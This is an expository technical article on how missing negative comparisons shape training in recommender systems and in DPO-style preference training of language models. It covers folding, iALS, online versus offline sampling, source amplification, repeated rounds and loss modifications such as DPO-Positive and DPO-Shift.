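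Combining models gives some evidence that missing comparisons mattered too. The researchers joined the vectors of a model trained on random negatives with those of a second model, and tried several candidates for the second. The one trained on unclicked results raised recall the most, by 4.39% over the baseline. Its negatives therefore contained useful information, as long as another model kept unrelated documents out of the results. When it instead re-ranked the first model's results, its benefit shrank as the number of results to re-rank grew. (Joining the vectors also lost much of its benefit once the researchers compressed them for live use, so they chose a different combination.)

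Mixing random and hard negatives in training also worked. Recall improved as the researchers increased the ratio of random to hard negatives, and levelled off at 100 to 1. Recall was highest with hard negatives taken from results ranked between 101 and 500, rather than with the hardest ones.

### Folding

When training never compares two groups of items, the groups can end up in the same part of the vector space by chance. Xin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Folding*. They define folding as the unintentional overlap of unrelated groups of users and items, caused by handling missing data badly. Its typical symptom is a few absurd recommendations in a list of good ones.

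Google's *Softmax training*, a page from a course on recommenders, illustrates folding with videos in different languages. Most people watch videos in one language, so the data show how videos in the same language relate to one another but contain little information about how French videos relate to Korean ones.

The geometry explains why the loss can't separate them. Suppose the model has two dimensions, and training compares only videos in the same language. A viewer of French videos has the vector $(2, 0)$, and two French videos have $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$. A viewer of Korean videos has $(0, 2)$, and two Korean videos have $(0, 1.6)$ and $(0, 0.5)$. Rotating all the Korean vectors together by 90 degrees leaves every dot product within the Korean group unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. But it greatly changes the French viewer's scores:

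| French viewer's score for | French video 1 | French video 2 | Korean video 1 | Korean video 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rotation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the rotation | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |

After the rotation, a Korean video ranks first for someone who watches only French ones. BPR's penalty on large parameters can't prevent this, because a rotation preserves the length of every vector. Adding one type of cross-language comparison helps. If training sometimes uses Korean video 1 as a negative for the French viewer, with French video 1 as the chosen item, the rotation raises the loss on that triple from 0.05 to 0.80.

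Real groups are seldom completely separate. Some people watch videos in both languages, and their choices connect the two groups. *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail* (2019) accordingly links folding to an uneven distribution of ratings. Small models are also more prone to folding, because they have fewer dimensions in which to keep groups apart. In 16 dimensions, at most 32 directions can all have zero or negative dot products with one another, so with more than 32 groups, some must overlap.

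Ordinary accuracy measures can miss folding because they are based on how many good items a list contains and where those items rank, so a mildly disappointing recommendation scores the same as an absurd one. Xin and colleagues devised a separate measure of folding and tested it on synthetic and real data. They found that tuning a model for the usual measures can increase folding.

Krichene, Gartrell and Calauzenes (2019), in *Embedding Models for Recommendation Under Contextual Constraints*, deliberately created the conditions for folding. From a MovieLens dataset with 943 users and 1,682 films, they selected training data in which the ratings of horror films did not overlap with those of other films. They then tested whether models could tell that horror films suit adults but not children under 14. The training data contained no explicit examples of children rejecting horror films.

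Each model was trained with ten random seeds and evaluated by the probability that it would score a suitable pair of user and film above an unsuitable one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary matrix factorization could score 0.5 or lower on horror films, depending on the seed. A neural version that also used information about the users and films learned the right structure with some seeds but not others. Matrix factorization did well on thrillers, which the data distinguished from other films only for users who were children.

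The rotation argument predicts this dependence on the seed. The data and the loss were the same in every run, so only the random initialization could determine how the horror group was positioned relative to the rest. However, the dataset is small, and the loss was a squared error on observed ratings rather than a pairwise loss.

The researchers' own model had a lower risk of failing on horror films, but it received the user's age and labels for horror films and thrillers as constraints that transform the user's vector. The improvement therefore reflects this extra information as well as the different design. It also depends on knowing in advance which groups need separating, so the model isn't a general solution to folding.

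### A small penalty on every item

Implicit alternating least squares (iALS), an older method for matrix factorization, takes the opposite approach to in-batch sampling. It includes every combination of user and item in the loss, whether or not the log contains it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{iALS}} = \sum_{(u,i)\in S} (\hat{x}_{ui} - 1)^2 + \alpha_0 \sum_{u}\sum_{i} \hat{x}_{ui}^2 + \lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$$

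Here $S$ is the set of recorded interactions. The first term pulls their scores toward 1, and the second pulls all scores toward 0 with weight $\alpha_0$, which is usually well below 1.

For a group of identical users, if the model can set each score freely and $\lambda$ is zero, the best score for an item is $\pi/(\pi+\alpha_0)$, where $\pi$ is the share of the group that has chosen it. With $\alpha_0$ at 0.1, an item that 5% of the group has chosen gets a score of 0.33, one that 1% has chosen gets 0.09, and one that nobody has chosen gets 0. Without the penalty, the first two would both get 1 and the loss would not determine the third, so a model that shares parameters between items could predict 1 for everything.

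The penalty also discourages folding. In the example with French and Korean videos, the rotation raises the sum of squared scores between the groups from 0 to 21.2. With $\alpha_0$ at 0.1, the loss rises by 2.1, so training favours the arrangement that keeps the groups apart.

Including every pair sounds expensive. One MovieLens benchmark has 136,677 users and 20,108 films, which makes 2.7 billion pairs. But if the rows of $W$ are the user vectors and the rows of $H$ the item vectors, the double sum equals

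$$\sum_{f,g} \big(W^{\top}W\big)_{fg}\,\big(H^{\top}H\big)_{fg}$$

Each matrix has only as many rows and columns as the vectors have dimensions, so the computer never has to list the pairs. *Efficient Training on Very Large Corpora via Gramian Estimation* (Krichene, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to neural networks by keeping running estimates of these matrices. On large datasets, this version trained faster and generalized better than traditional sampling of negatives.

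*Fast Matrix Factorization for Online Recommendation with Implicit Feedback* (2017) provides the most direct evidence that the penalty matters. It varied the penalty's weight in a single model. Accuracy fell sharply as the weight approached zero, and also fell when the weight was too large. The best weight for each missing entry was 0.02 on Yelp reviews and 0.0001 on Amazon reviews. Features can't explain these changes in accuracy, because the model and data stayed the same as the weight varied. But the weight applies to all missing entries at once, so the test doesn't separate items nobody had reviewed from popular items a particular user hadn't reviewed.

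With a well-chosen weight, iALS competes with much newer methods. In *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised its recall in the top 20 from 0.36 in earlier studies to 0.395 on the MovieLens benchmark, and from 0.211 to 0.309 on a dataset of songs. Other researchers had measured 0.314 and 0.206 for WARP, a pairwise ranking loss. Much of iALS's advantage may come from careful tuning and very long vectors (2,048 and 8,192 dimensions), since earlier iALS results with the same loss were lower.

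Researchers disagree about how much weight to give missing entries. The 2017 study expected that weighting them the same as recorded interactions would harm accuracy. Ayoub, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Weighting Improve Matrix Factorization for Recommender Systems?*, found that large models trained with equal weights often matched or outperformed models that gave interactions more weight. Smaller models could still benefit from the extra weight, perhaps because they can't fit the interactions and the missing entries equally well. Every model in this comparison still pushed down unobserved items to some degree, so the result doesn't support leaving them out of training.

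## What recommenders predict for language models, and how the predictions fare

The evidence on recommenders suggests four predictions about language models trained on preference pairs. These are inferences, since the recommender studies did not test them on language models.

- Training doesn't reliably demote bad responses that never appear as rejected, so pairs drawn from the model's own outputs should help.
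- When chosen and rejected responses come from different sources, training amplifies whatever marks the chosen source.
- The model's output concentrates on typical responses, as recommendations concentrate on popular items.
- Repeated rounds of training on the model's own outputs compound these changes.

### Pairs drawn from the model's own outputs

Google Play's recommender improved when apps from the whole store could serve as negatives. A language model can't draw negatives from a list of all responses, but it can sample from itself. If a bad response gains probability, it soon appears among the samples, and a labeller can reject it.

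Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. Their first experiment used a small network, with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. A reward model trained on the same pairs also gave scores that were too high to some of the responses outside them, but PPO's KL penalty kept the probabilities of those responses low.

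They also prove that every solution PPO can find minimizes the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot find some DPO solutions. The proof of the second claim uses an example in which a response has a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. If every response has some reference probability, any DPO solution $\pi$ is also the RLHF optimum for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which fits the pairs equally well. PPO's advantage in practice must therefore come from how reward models generalize and from the penalty on sampled responses, not from a difference in which solutions the two methods can reach in principle.

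The larger experiments used Llama-2-7B and a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. All the models in the table first learned to imitate safe responses. Helpfulness is a reward model's score relative to a published safety-trained model, and higher is better.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the dataset's pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
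| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own outputs, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Sampling responses from the model made it much safer, as predicted, though less helpful. But each round also brought new labels from a reward model, more training and a new reference model. Removing pairs whose two responses were of the same type achieved most of the gain in safety without any new samples. This fits the refusal experiment, where training on pairs of two refusals made models refuse less.

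In programming, DPO failed even when it trained on the model's own outputs. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems after imitation training, none after DPO on fixed pairs, 3.2% after repeated rounds of DPO and 22.4% after PPO. The model trained on fixed pairs wrote many meaningless snippets. Wrong labels can't explain the failure of the repeated rounds, because test cases determined which programs were correct.

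On APPS, another programming benchmark, repeated rounds also lowered the model's score, from 38.6% to 34.2% on the easiest problems. Here the way the pairs were built may explain the drop. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each problem, and if none was correct, they used the dataset's solution as the chosen response. Many pairs therefore matched a program from the dataset with one from the model, and the two could differ in style as well as correctness.

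### A closer comparison of offline and online training

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model supplied new responses. In the offline run, the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated all the responses. In the online run, the current model generated the responses for each step. Semi-online runs updated the model that generated responses every few steps. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The researchers trained separate models for the two tasks.

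| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

This is better evidence for the prediction than a comparison with human-written pairs, because the offline responses were also the model's own. The runs differed in whether training could reject mistakes that the model had started to make after those responses were generated. The responses don't have to be refreshed constantly. On mathematics, refreshing them every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as online training, though the same interval was too unstable for training on general instructions.

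Some of the gap probably comes from repetition. The instruction data had 1,000 prompts, and a run of 1,500 steps went through them about 47 times. The online model trained on new responses in every pass, while the offline model trained on the same ones again. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the best checkpoint from each run, which limits the damage from overtraining but doesn't give the two models equal amounts of data.

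They also found that the probability of chosen responses did not fall substantially during online and semi-online training on mathematics, and that adding a loss term to keep it high didn't help. Likelihood displacement therefore doesn't always occur when pairs stay close to what the current model generates, although the refusal experiment shows that it can still occur when training starts with the model's own responses.

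Online sampling covers only the prompts used in training. Training with online DPO only on general instructions reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. The model had never sampled answers to the mathematics prompts, so its new mistakes on them could not appear as rejected responses in any preference pair.

Even a small share of the model's own outputs in the training data can help, though not on every benchmark. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, mixed rejected responses from the model into a fixed dataset. With good chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 when the model's responses made up 10% of the data, and rose no further at 20%. The gain was only about two points when the chosen responses were poor. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7 with the good chosen responses.

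### When fresh samples matter most

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found, in small artificial problems and in language models, that fresh samples from the model being trained help most when the best responses are unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model already favours good responses, imitating responses from a fixed dataset can be enough.

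A reward model trained on the original pairs labels the fresh samples, so they add no new human judgements. The benefit comes from applying the original judgements to responses the model now produces. Tajwar and colleagues also found that using fresh samples and explicitly training against bad responses have complementary benefits. Kim and colleagues similarly conclude that each new round can move the training distribution toward better responses, which makes the next optimization problem easier.

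Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the difference through coverage. For a trained model $\pi$, they consider the largest value of

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over all prompts and responses, when the reference model supplied the pairs. A guarantee that DPO will find the best model requires a limit on this ratio for every possible $\pi$. RLHF needs a limit only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty keeps training inside that region.

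A softmax gives every response some probability, so the ratio always has a finite limit, but that limit can be too large to be useful. With the Apertus vocabulary, there are more than $10^{511}$ sequences of 100 tokens, so at least one has a probability below $10^{-511}$. A model that always wrote that sequence would have a ratio above $10^{511}$. The theorem describes what the pairs can guarantee in the worst case, and DPO may still do well on a particular dataset.

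Song and colleagues also show why a shift toward unseen responses can be desirable. If the pairs contain only mediocre answers, a network may learn what makes one better than the other and so raise the probability of an excellent answer outside the data. Both training responses then lose probability to a better one. If responses share no parameters, DPO has no basis for this extrapolation and can raise the probability of a poor response instead.

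Pan and colleagues seem to contradict this with a theorem that DPO does not change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. Their theorem, like the similar one by Kim and colleagues, leaves out the effect of shared parameters.

Cho and colleagues argue that the shift comes partly from the DPO loss itself, not only from the lack of fresh samples. In a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell as DPO continued. They trained for 100 epochs, far more than usual, on 1% of a dataset, and did not identify which responses gained probability. Their argument is consistent with the results above, since fresh samples can compensate for a weakness in the loss without removing it.

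### Why the source of each response can matter

Pan and colleagues derive the same $p/q$ formula for DPO as the recommender study behind SPRec, also assuming independent draws. The formula doesn't require the labels to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it has no term for quality. Any feature that is more common in the chosen source than in the rejected source gets a higher implicit reward.

Suppose 60% of chosen answers use bullet points, compared with 20% of rejected ones and 30% of the reference model's own, and the answers differ in no other way. The ratio $p/q$ is 3 for answers with bullet points and 0.5 for those without. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal share of answers with bullet points is

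$$\frac{0.3 \times 3}{0.3 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.72$$

This is already above the 60% in the chosen source. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal model would omit bullet points about once in 26 million answers. A short training run moves the model in this direction but stops well before this point.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, turn the formula around and ask which rejected responses would teach a given target. If the chosen responses come from the reference model and the target is $\pi^*$, the rejected responses should follow

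$$q(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Raising the use of bullet points from 30% to 50% with $\beta$ at 0.1 requires a rejected source that uses them 28.3% of the time. The chosen and rejected sources then differ by less than two percentage points, so the optimum is very sensitive to small stylistic differences. Won and colleagues confirmed the theory in an artificial model with a separate logit for each output, where DPO recovered the target. Both the theory and this test assume that the pairs cover all possible outputs.

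The strongest evidence from a full-size language model is the transfer of sycophancy in the Olmo data, which reversed when the two sources swapped roles. A preference for correct answers alone could not have produced that result.

The amplification weakens during training if the rejected responses come from the current model while the chosen source stays fixed. Pan and colleagues show that, for small $\beta$, DPO then approximately imitates the chosen responses, with a weak pull toward the reference model. As the model picks up the chosen source's habits, they also appear more often among the rejected responses, so the loss reinforces them less. In the example, the use of bullet points would approach roughly 60% instead of nearly 100%.

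Their experiment supports this. On UltraFeedback prompts, the online version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for continued imitation training. On a smaller dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. The results on four other benchmarks were also close, though similar scores don't prove that the two models write alike.

### Why sampling frequency cancels in ordinary preference pairs

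The amplification does not apply to ordinary human preference data, where one model writes both responses and a person chooses between them. Because the person chooses by comparing the two, the chosen and rejected responses are not independent draws.

Let $\mu(y)$ be the frequency with which the sampler produces response $y$. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, a pair with $a$ chosen over $b$ arises with probability $2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$. The reverse pair arises with probability $2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(b)-r(a))$. The loss is lowest when the difference in implicit reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities:

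$$s(a)-s(b) = \log\frac{2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))}{2\mu(a)\mu(b)\,\sigma(r(b)-r(a))} = r(a)-r(b)$$

The frequencies cancel, and only the difference in reward remains.

Suppose the sampler writes a plain answer 90% of the time and a better answer, with a reward 1 higher, 10% of the time. Among 1,000 pairs, about 810 contain two plain answers, 10 contain two better ones and 180 contain one of each. Labellers prefer the better answer in 132 of those 180.

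| | Times chosen | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 858 | 942 |
| Better answer | 142 | 58 |

Training favours the better answer even though the plain answer makes up 86% of the chosen responses. Pairs of identical answers have no effect because their gradients cancel. In the other pairs, both answers appear equally often, so only their win rates matter. A popular item in a recommender has an advantage because it is often the chosen item and rarely a random negative, whereas a common answer from a shared sampler is often chosen and often rejected.

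Pan and colleagues' gradient formula shows what the sampler can still affect. To a first approximation, the push on a response's implicit reward is proportional to

$$\mu(y)\,\Big(\text{average true win rate of } y - \text{win rate that the model predicts}\Big)$$

where both averages are over the responses paired with $y$. A common response gets larger updates while the prediction is wrong, but the push disappears once the two win rates agree. The sampler changes how quickly and accurately the model learns, not the exact optimum.

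This exact cancellation requires enough labels for each comparison, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a model that can represent the true rewards. If the model has too few parameters, the frequency of comparisons matters again, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. If labellers reward a style, such as long answers, their preference for it becomes part of $r$ and doesn't cancel.

Some datasets combine elements of both cases. For example, a pool of language models may write the responses while a judge selects the best and worst. A stronger model's habits then become more common among the chosen responses, but they help predict the label only if they are related to the judge's preferences. Amplification depends on whether the source of each response determines its role, so knowing that the responses came from several sources isn't enough to predict it.

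The quality of the chosen source may matter more than that of the rejected source. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with a reward model. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, replacing a low-quality chosen response with the best one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, the score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 as the rejected response changed. They explain that $p/q$ hardly changes where it matters if two rejected sources differ only in responses that are rare in the chosen source. The rejected source still matters, however, as the experiments on sycophancy show.

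### Typical responses and annotators' taste

Popular items gain an advantage in recommenders partly because users' choices reflect exposure as well as taste. The counterpart in language models may be typical text, meaning text that is likely under the reference model. Training could concentrate a model's output on typical text because people prefer it, or because the training method sharpens the distribution even if they don't.

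*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) calls the first cause typicality bias. The paper is best known for a prompting method that asks a model for several answers together with their probabilities. It supposes that the reward behind human labels contains a bonus for familiar text:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the quality of the response and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the RLHF optimum gives

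$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is zero, equally good responses keep their relative probabilities, while a positive $\alpha$ favours those that were already likely. The table shows the effect on four equally good answers with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Strength of the bias | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
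|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 | below 0.001 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is $1+1/\beta$, the same as for a recommender whose reference model already matches users' choices and whose negatives are random. The extra factor in the language model comes from the labels rather than the sampling rule, as it does in the recommender, so sampling both responses from one model doesn't cancel it. The study found evidence of this bias in human ratings, even among answers rated equally correct.

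Typicality bias can't explain every loss of variety, because concentration also occurs when no person judges the answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, a program checked whether the final answer was correct, yet the average entropy of the next-token distribution still fell sharply in online and semi-online DPO. It also fell in GRPO, which doesn't use a pairwise loss, so this kind of concentration doesn't require a pairwise loss either.

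The fall was smaller on general instructions, where a reward model judged the responses. If inherited human taste were the main cause, one might expect a larger fall there. But the tasks also differed in other ways, since mathematics had only correct and incorrect answers, while the reward model gave finer scores and improved more gradually. A model that becomes confident in a correct calculation may lose entropy without losing anything users value.

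Lanchantin and colleagues found no comparable fall in entropy with offline DPO, but their measurement could not have detected one, because they calculated entropy on sampled responses that didn't come from the current model in the offline run. Ren and Sutherland found that the most likely next tokens gained probability during DPO, which suggests that offline DPO can sharpen distributions.

Tajwar and colleagues regard some concentration as useful. Methods that sample from the model or lower the probability of bad responses can quickly concentrate on a subset of high-reward responses, whereas imitation training spreads probability over all of them. Concentrating on one good answer does little harm for a factual question, but it can make the output repetitive when a user asks for ten story ideas.

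Won and colleagues predict that training on much preference data will spread the model's output rather than concentrate it. They normalize the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over all responses to get a distribution, and argue that training tends to spread the model's output when this distribution has high entropy and to concentrate it when the entropy is low. Instruction-following data would fall in the high-entropy case because an answer can improve in many ways. They report that such data usually have high entropy and produce likelihood displacement, while low entropy is more useful for factual questions.

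The relation between the two kinds of entropy is not strict. Take a reference model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three answers:

| Trained model | Entropy of its output | Entropy of the normalized ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

The reference model's output entropy is 0.80. The second trained model's output is more spread out than the reference model's, but its ratios have lower entropy than those of the model whose output became more concentrated. Nonsense and fluent text also count equally in the ratios when their probabilities have changed by the same factor, so for long responses we may learn little from the ratios about what users see.

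The evidence therefore supports concentration under some conditions, but it doesn't show that pairwise losses always favour typical responses. A direct test would be to train one model on biased labels and another on unbiased labels for the same prompts, then compare how varied their complete answers are. Token entropy isn't a substitute, because two answers can express the same idea in different words.

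### Repeated rounds

A recommender influences which items people see, and their later choices become new training data. Training a language model can create a similar loop when the model's outputs are used for the next preference pairs and its latest version becomes the reference model.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this loop mainly with IPO, whose optimum has a simple form. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that labellers prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the frequency of $j$ among the sampled responses. With $\beta$ defined as in DPO, the optimum is

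$$\pi^*_i \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big)$$

The score of a response is its average win rate against sampled responses. Unlike the DPO optimum under Bradley-Terry labels, this score depends on the sampler, and sampling good responses more often widens the gap between their scores. Suppose A has a reward 1 higher than B, and both nearly always beat C. If C makes up 80% of samples and A and B 10% each, A and B have similar win rates, and training with $\beta$ at 0.1 multiplies the ratio of A to B by about 1.8. If A and B make up 45% each and C the remaining 10%, the factor is 8.1.

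Chen and colleagues add two settings for repeated rounds. The setting $a$ controls how closely the new reference model follows the current model: zero keeps the original reference, and one replaces it completely. The setting $\lambda$ is the share of samples from the current model. The next model is then

$$\pi_{t+1,i} \propto \pi_{t,i}^{\,a}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref},i}^{\,1-a}\;\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_{t,j}\Big)$$

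A case with only two responses separates the effect of the reference model from that of sampling. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time. A's average win rate is then 0.1 higher than B's for any mixture of samples, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 each round adds 1 to the log-ratio of A to B. The table shows the probability of A when A and B start out equally likely.

| How the reference model changes | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
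|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $a = 0$ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $a = 0.9$ | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.999 | 0.99995 |
| Replaced each round, $a = 1$ | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99995 | 1 |

A modest preference becomes near certainty because each new reference model includes the gains of the last round. Sampling from the current model adds nothing to the effect in this example, but it can when there are more responses, because the opponents change. Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the reference each round moves all probability to the top response if preferences follow a consistent order and win rates are larger between responses further apart in that order. With partial replacement, the limit moves closer to this extreme as $\lambda/(\beta(1-a))$ grows.

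Preferences can also form a cycle, in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preferred response wins with probability $0.5+c$, the equal distribution is unstable when

$$a^2 + \frac{c^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Suppose the win rate is 70%, the reference model is fixed and every sample comes from the current model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the left-hand side is 1.33, so the model keeps moving between the three responses. Either taking half the samples from a fixed, uniform source or doubling $\beta$ reduces the left-hand side to 0.33 and makes the equal distribution stable.

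The researchers simulated these rounds with scored responses from the HelpSteer dataset. They built 4,924 sets of four responses with a consistent order and 118 with cycles. More self-reference, more sampling from the current model or a smaller $\beta$ made the ordered cases more concentrated and the cyclic ones less stable. A similar analysis of DPO gave the same qualitative results.

The simulations used no language model and gave every response its own logit. They also picked a rating criterion at random for each pair of responses, which made cycles more likely. The simulations show what the update rule can do over as many as 3,000 rounds, but developers usually run only a few.

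Results from trained models are mixed. In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, which replaced the reference model each round, harmful content fell steadily over four rounds. Helpfulness stayed well below that of the model trained on fixed pairs but didn't fall steadily between rounds. The researchers didn't measure variety, so the experiment can't show whether the responses became more alike.

Lanchantin and colleagues found an instability that Chen and colleagues' theory does not predict. In online mathematics training, keeping the reference model fixed increased the risk that responses would suddenly become very short and less accurate, especially with faster training. Updating the reference made the run more stable, even though, in the theory, this strengthens self-reinforcement. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect the cause was a mixture of very short and very long responses, which a model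 with four fixed outputs can't represent.

Repeated rounds can therefore compound a change, whether it comes from drift among unlabelled responses or from the labels themselves. Fresh labels can correct a bad response that has become common, but they can also reinforce a mistake that the labeller makes every time. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on general instructions, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length.

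### Where the analogy is weak

A recommender can list its catalogue and draw any item as a negative, but text drawn uniformly from all token sequences would almost all be nonsense. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the log-probability of a random 100-token sequence averages −1,178 or lower under any model. Lowering the log-probability of such a negative by another 10 would widen the DPO margin without changing anything a user could notice.

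In BPR, an item that already scores far below the chosen one gets almost no update. In DPO, every implicit reward starts at zero, so even a nonsense response used as a negative gets the full initial weight of 0.5 and takes up training effort. Samples from the model are more useful negatives because they contain its plausible mistakes, although they seldom include its rare ones.

BPR scores aren't normalized the way a language model's probabilities are, but this matters less for rankings than it seems, since an untouched item in a recommender also moves up when the items above it fall. The larger difference is in what users see, because a recommender may show its top item on every visit, while a bad response with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 answers from a language model.

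Pretraining also gives language models a better starting point than recommenders have. In a recommender, a new item with its own random vector can rank highly by chance. A pretrained language model has already learned grammar, facts and common patterns from a huge amount of text, so most bad sentences start out extremely unlikely and don't all need to serve as negatives to stay that way.

This helps explain why offline DPO often works despite its tiny coverage. In Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison, it nearly doubled the starting model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The same fact also limits what small, randomly initialized networks can show about language models. That includes the network in which Xu and colleagues saw an unseen response's probability rise to 0.23. Bad responses that pretraining has made plausible, such as common false claims or compliance with a harmful request, are a more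 serious risk than nonsense, because a much smaller change can make them frequent.

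## Ways to control what happens to unseen responses

Most remedies for these side effects change the DPO loss. Many constrain only the two responses in each pair, while a few add a term for responses outside the pair. Developers can also change the data instead, either by filtering out pairs with high CHES scores or by sampling new pairs from the model during training.

### Holding up the chosen response

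The simplest remedy adds a term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, that trains the model to imitate the chosen response while DPO widens the margin. In the refusal experiment, a term of this kind prevented the fall in refusals. DPO-Positive, as Asadi and colleagues describe it, steps in only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(m - \lambda\max\Big(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\Big)$$

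The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. While the penalty is active, the loss weights the chosen response's gradient $1+\lambda/\beta$ times as heavily as the rejected one's. A step then lowers the chosen response's probability only if $g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$ exceeds $(1+\lambda/\beta)\lVert g(y_w)\rVert^2$, a harder condition to meet than under DPO. The penalty adds almost no computation because it uses log-probabilities that DPO already computes.

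Neither term applies to unseen responses. In the example where "No" is the preferred response and "Never" is the rejected one, the DPO-Positive penalty is zero until a total step of about 3, when "No" falls below its starting probability. By then the probability of the unseen response "Yes" has risen from 0.09 to 0.37.

### Making a joint fall costly

The DPO loss doesn't change when both responses in a pair lose the same amount of log-probability. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, remove this freedom by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

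$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - f\,s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

If both log-probabilities fall by 10 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the difference inside the brackets shrinks by $1-f$, so the loss rises when $f$ is below 1 and falls when $f$ is above 1. This fits what Yang and colleagues found when they set $f$ to 1.05 and their Llama 3-8B model soon produced unreadable text.

They analyse the method through a single training step. Compared with DPO, the step changes the chosen response's log-probability by an extra amount proportional to

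$$(1-f)\;g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l)$$

and the margin by an extra amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\big(g(y_w)\cdot g(y_l) - \lVert g(y_l)\rVert^2\big)$$

If the two gradients have a positive dot product, the chosen response gains. The margin usually shrinks, because $\lVert g(y_l)\rVert^2$ is usually the larger term. The theorem uses the same weight on the pair for both methods, and this is exact only at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero.

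For Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs, the first quantity was positive in 71.4% of cases and the second was negative in 81.7%. DPO-Shift therefore makes the chosen response less likely than DPO does in more than a quarter of the pairs. The new loss also falls when both responses become more likely together, so rejected responses can become more likely too. In the experiments, smaller values of $f$ made both kinds of response more likely.

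With $f$ at 0.95, the trained model's perplexity on chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that mean was about 22% instead of 5%.

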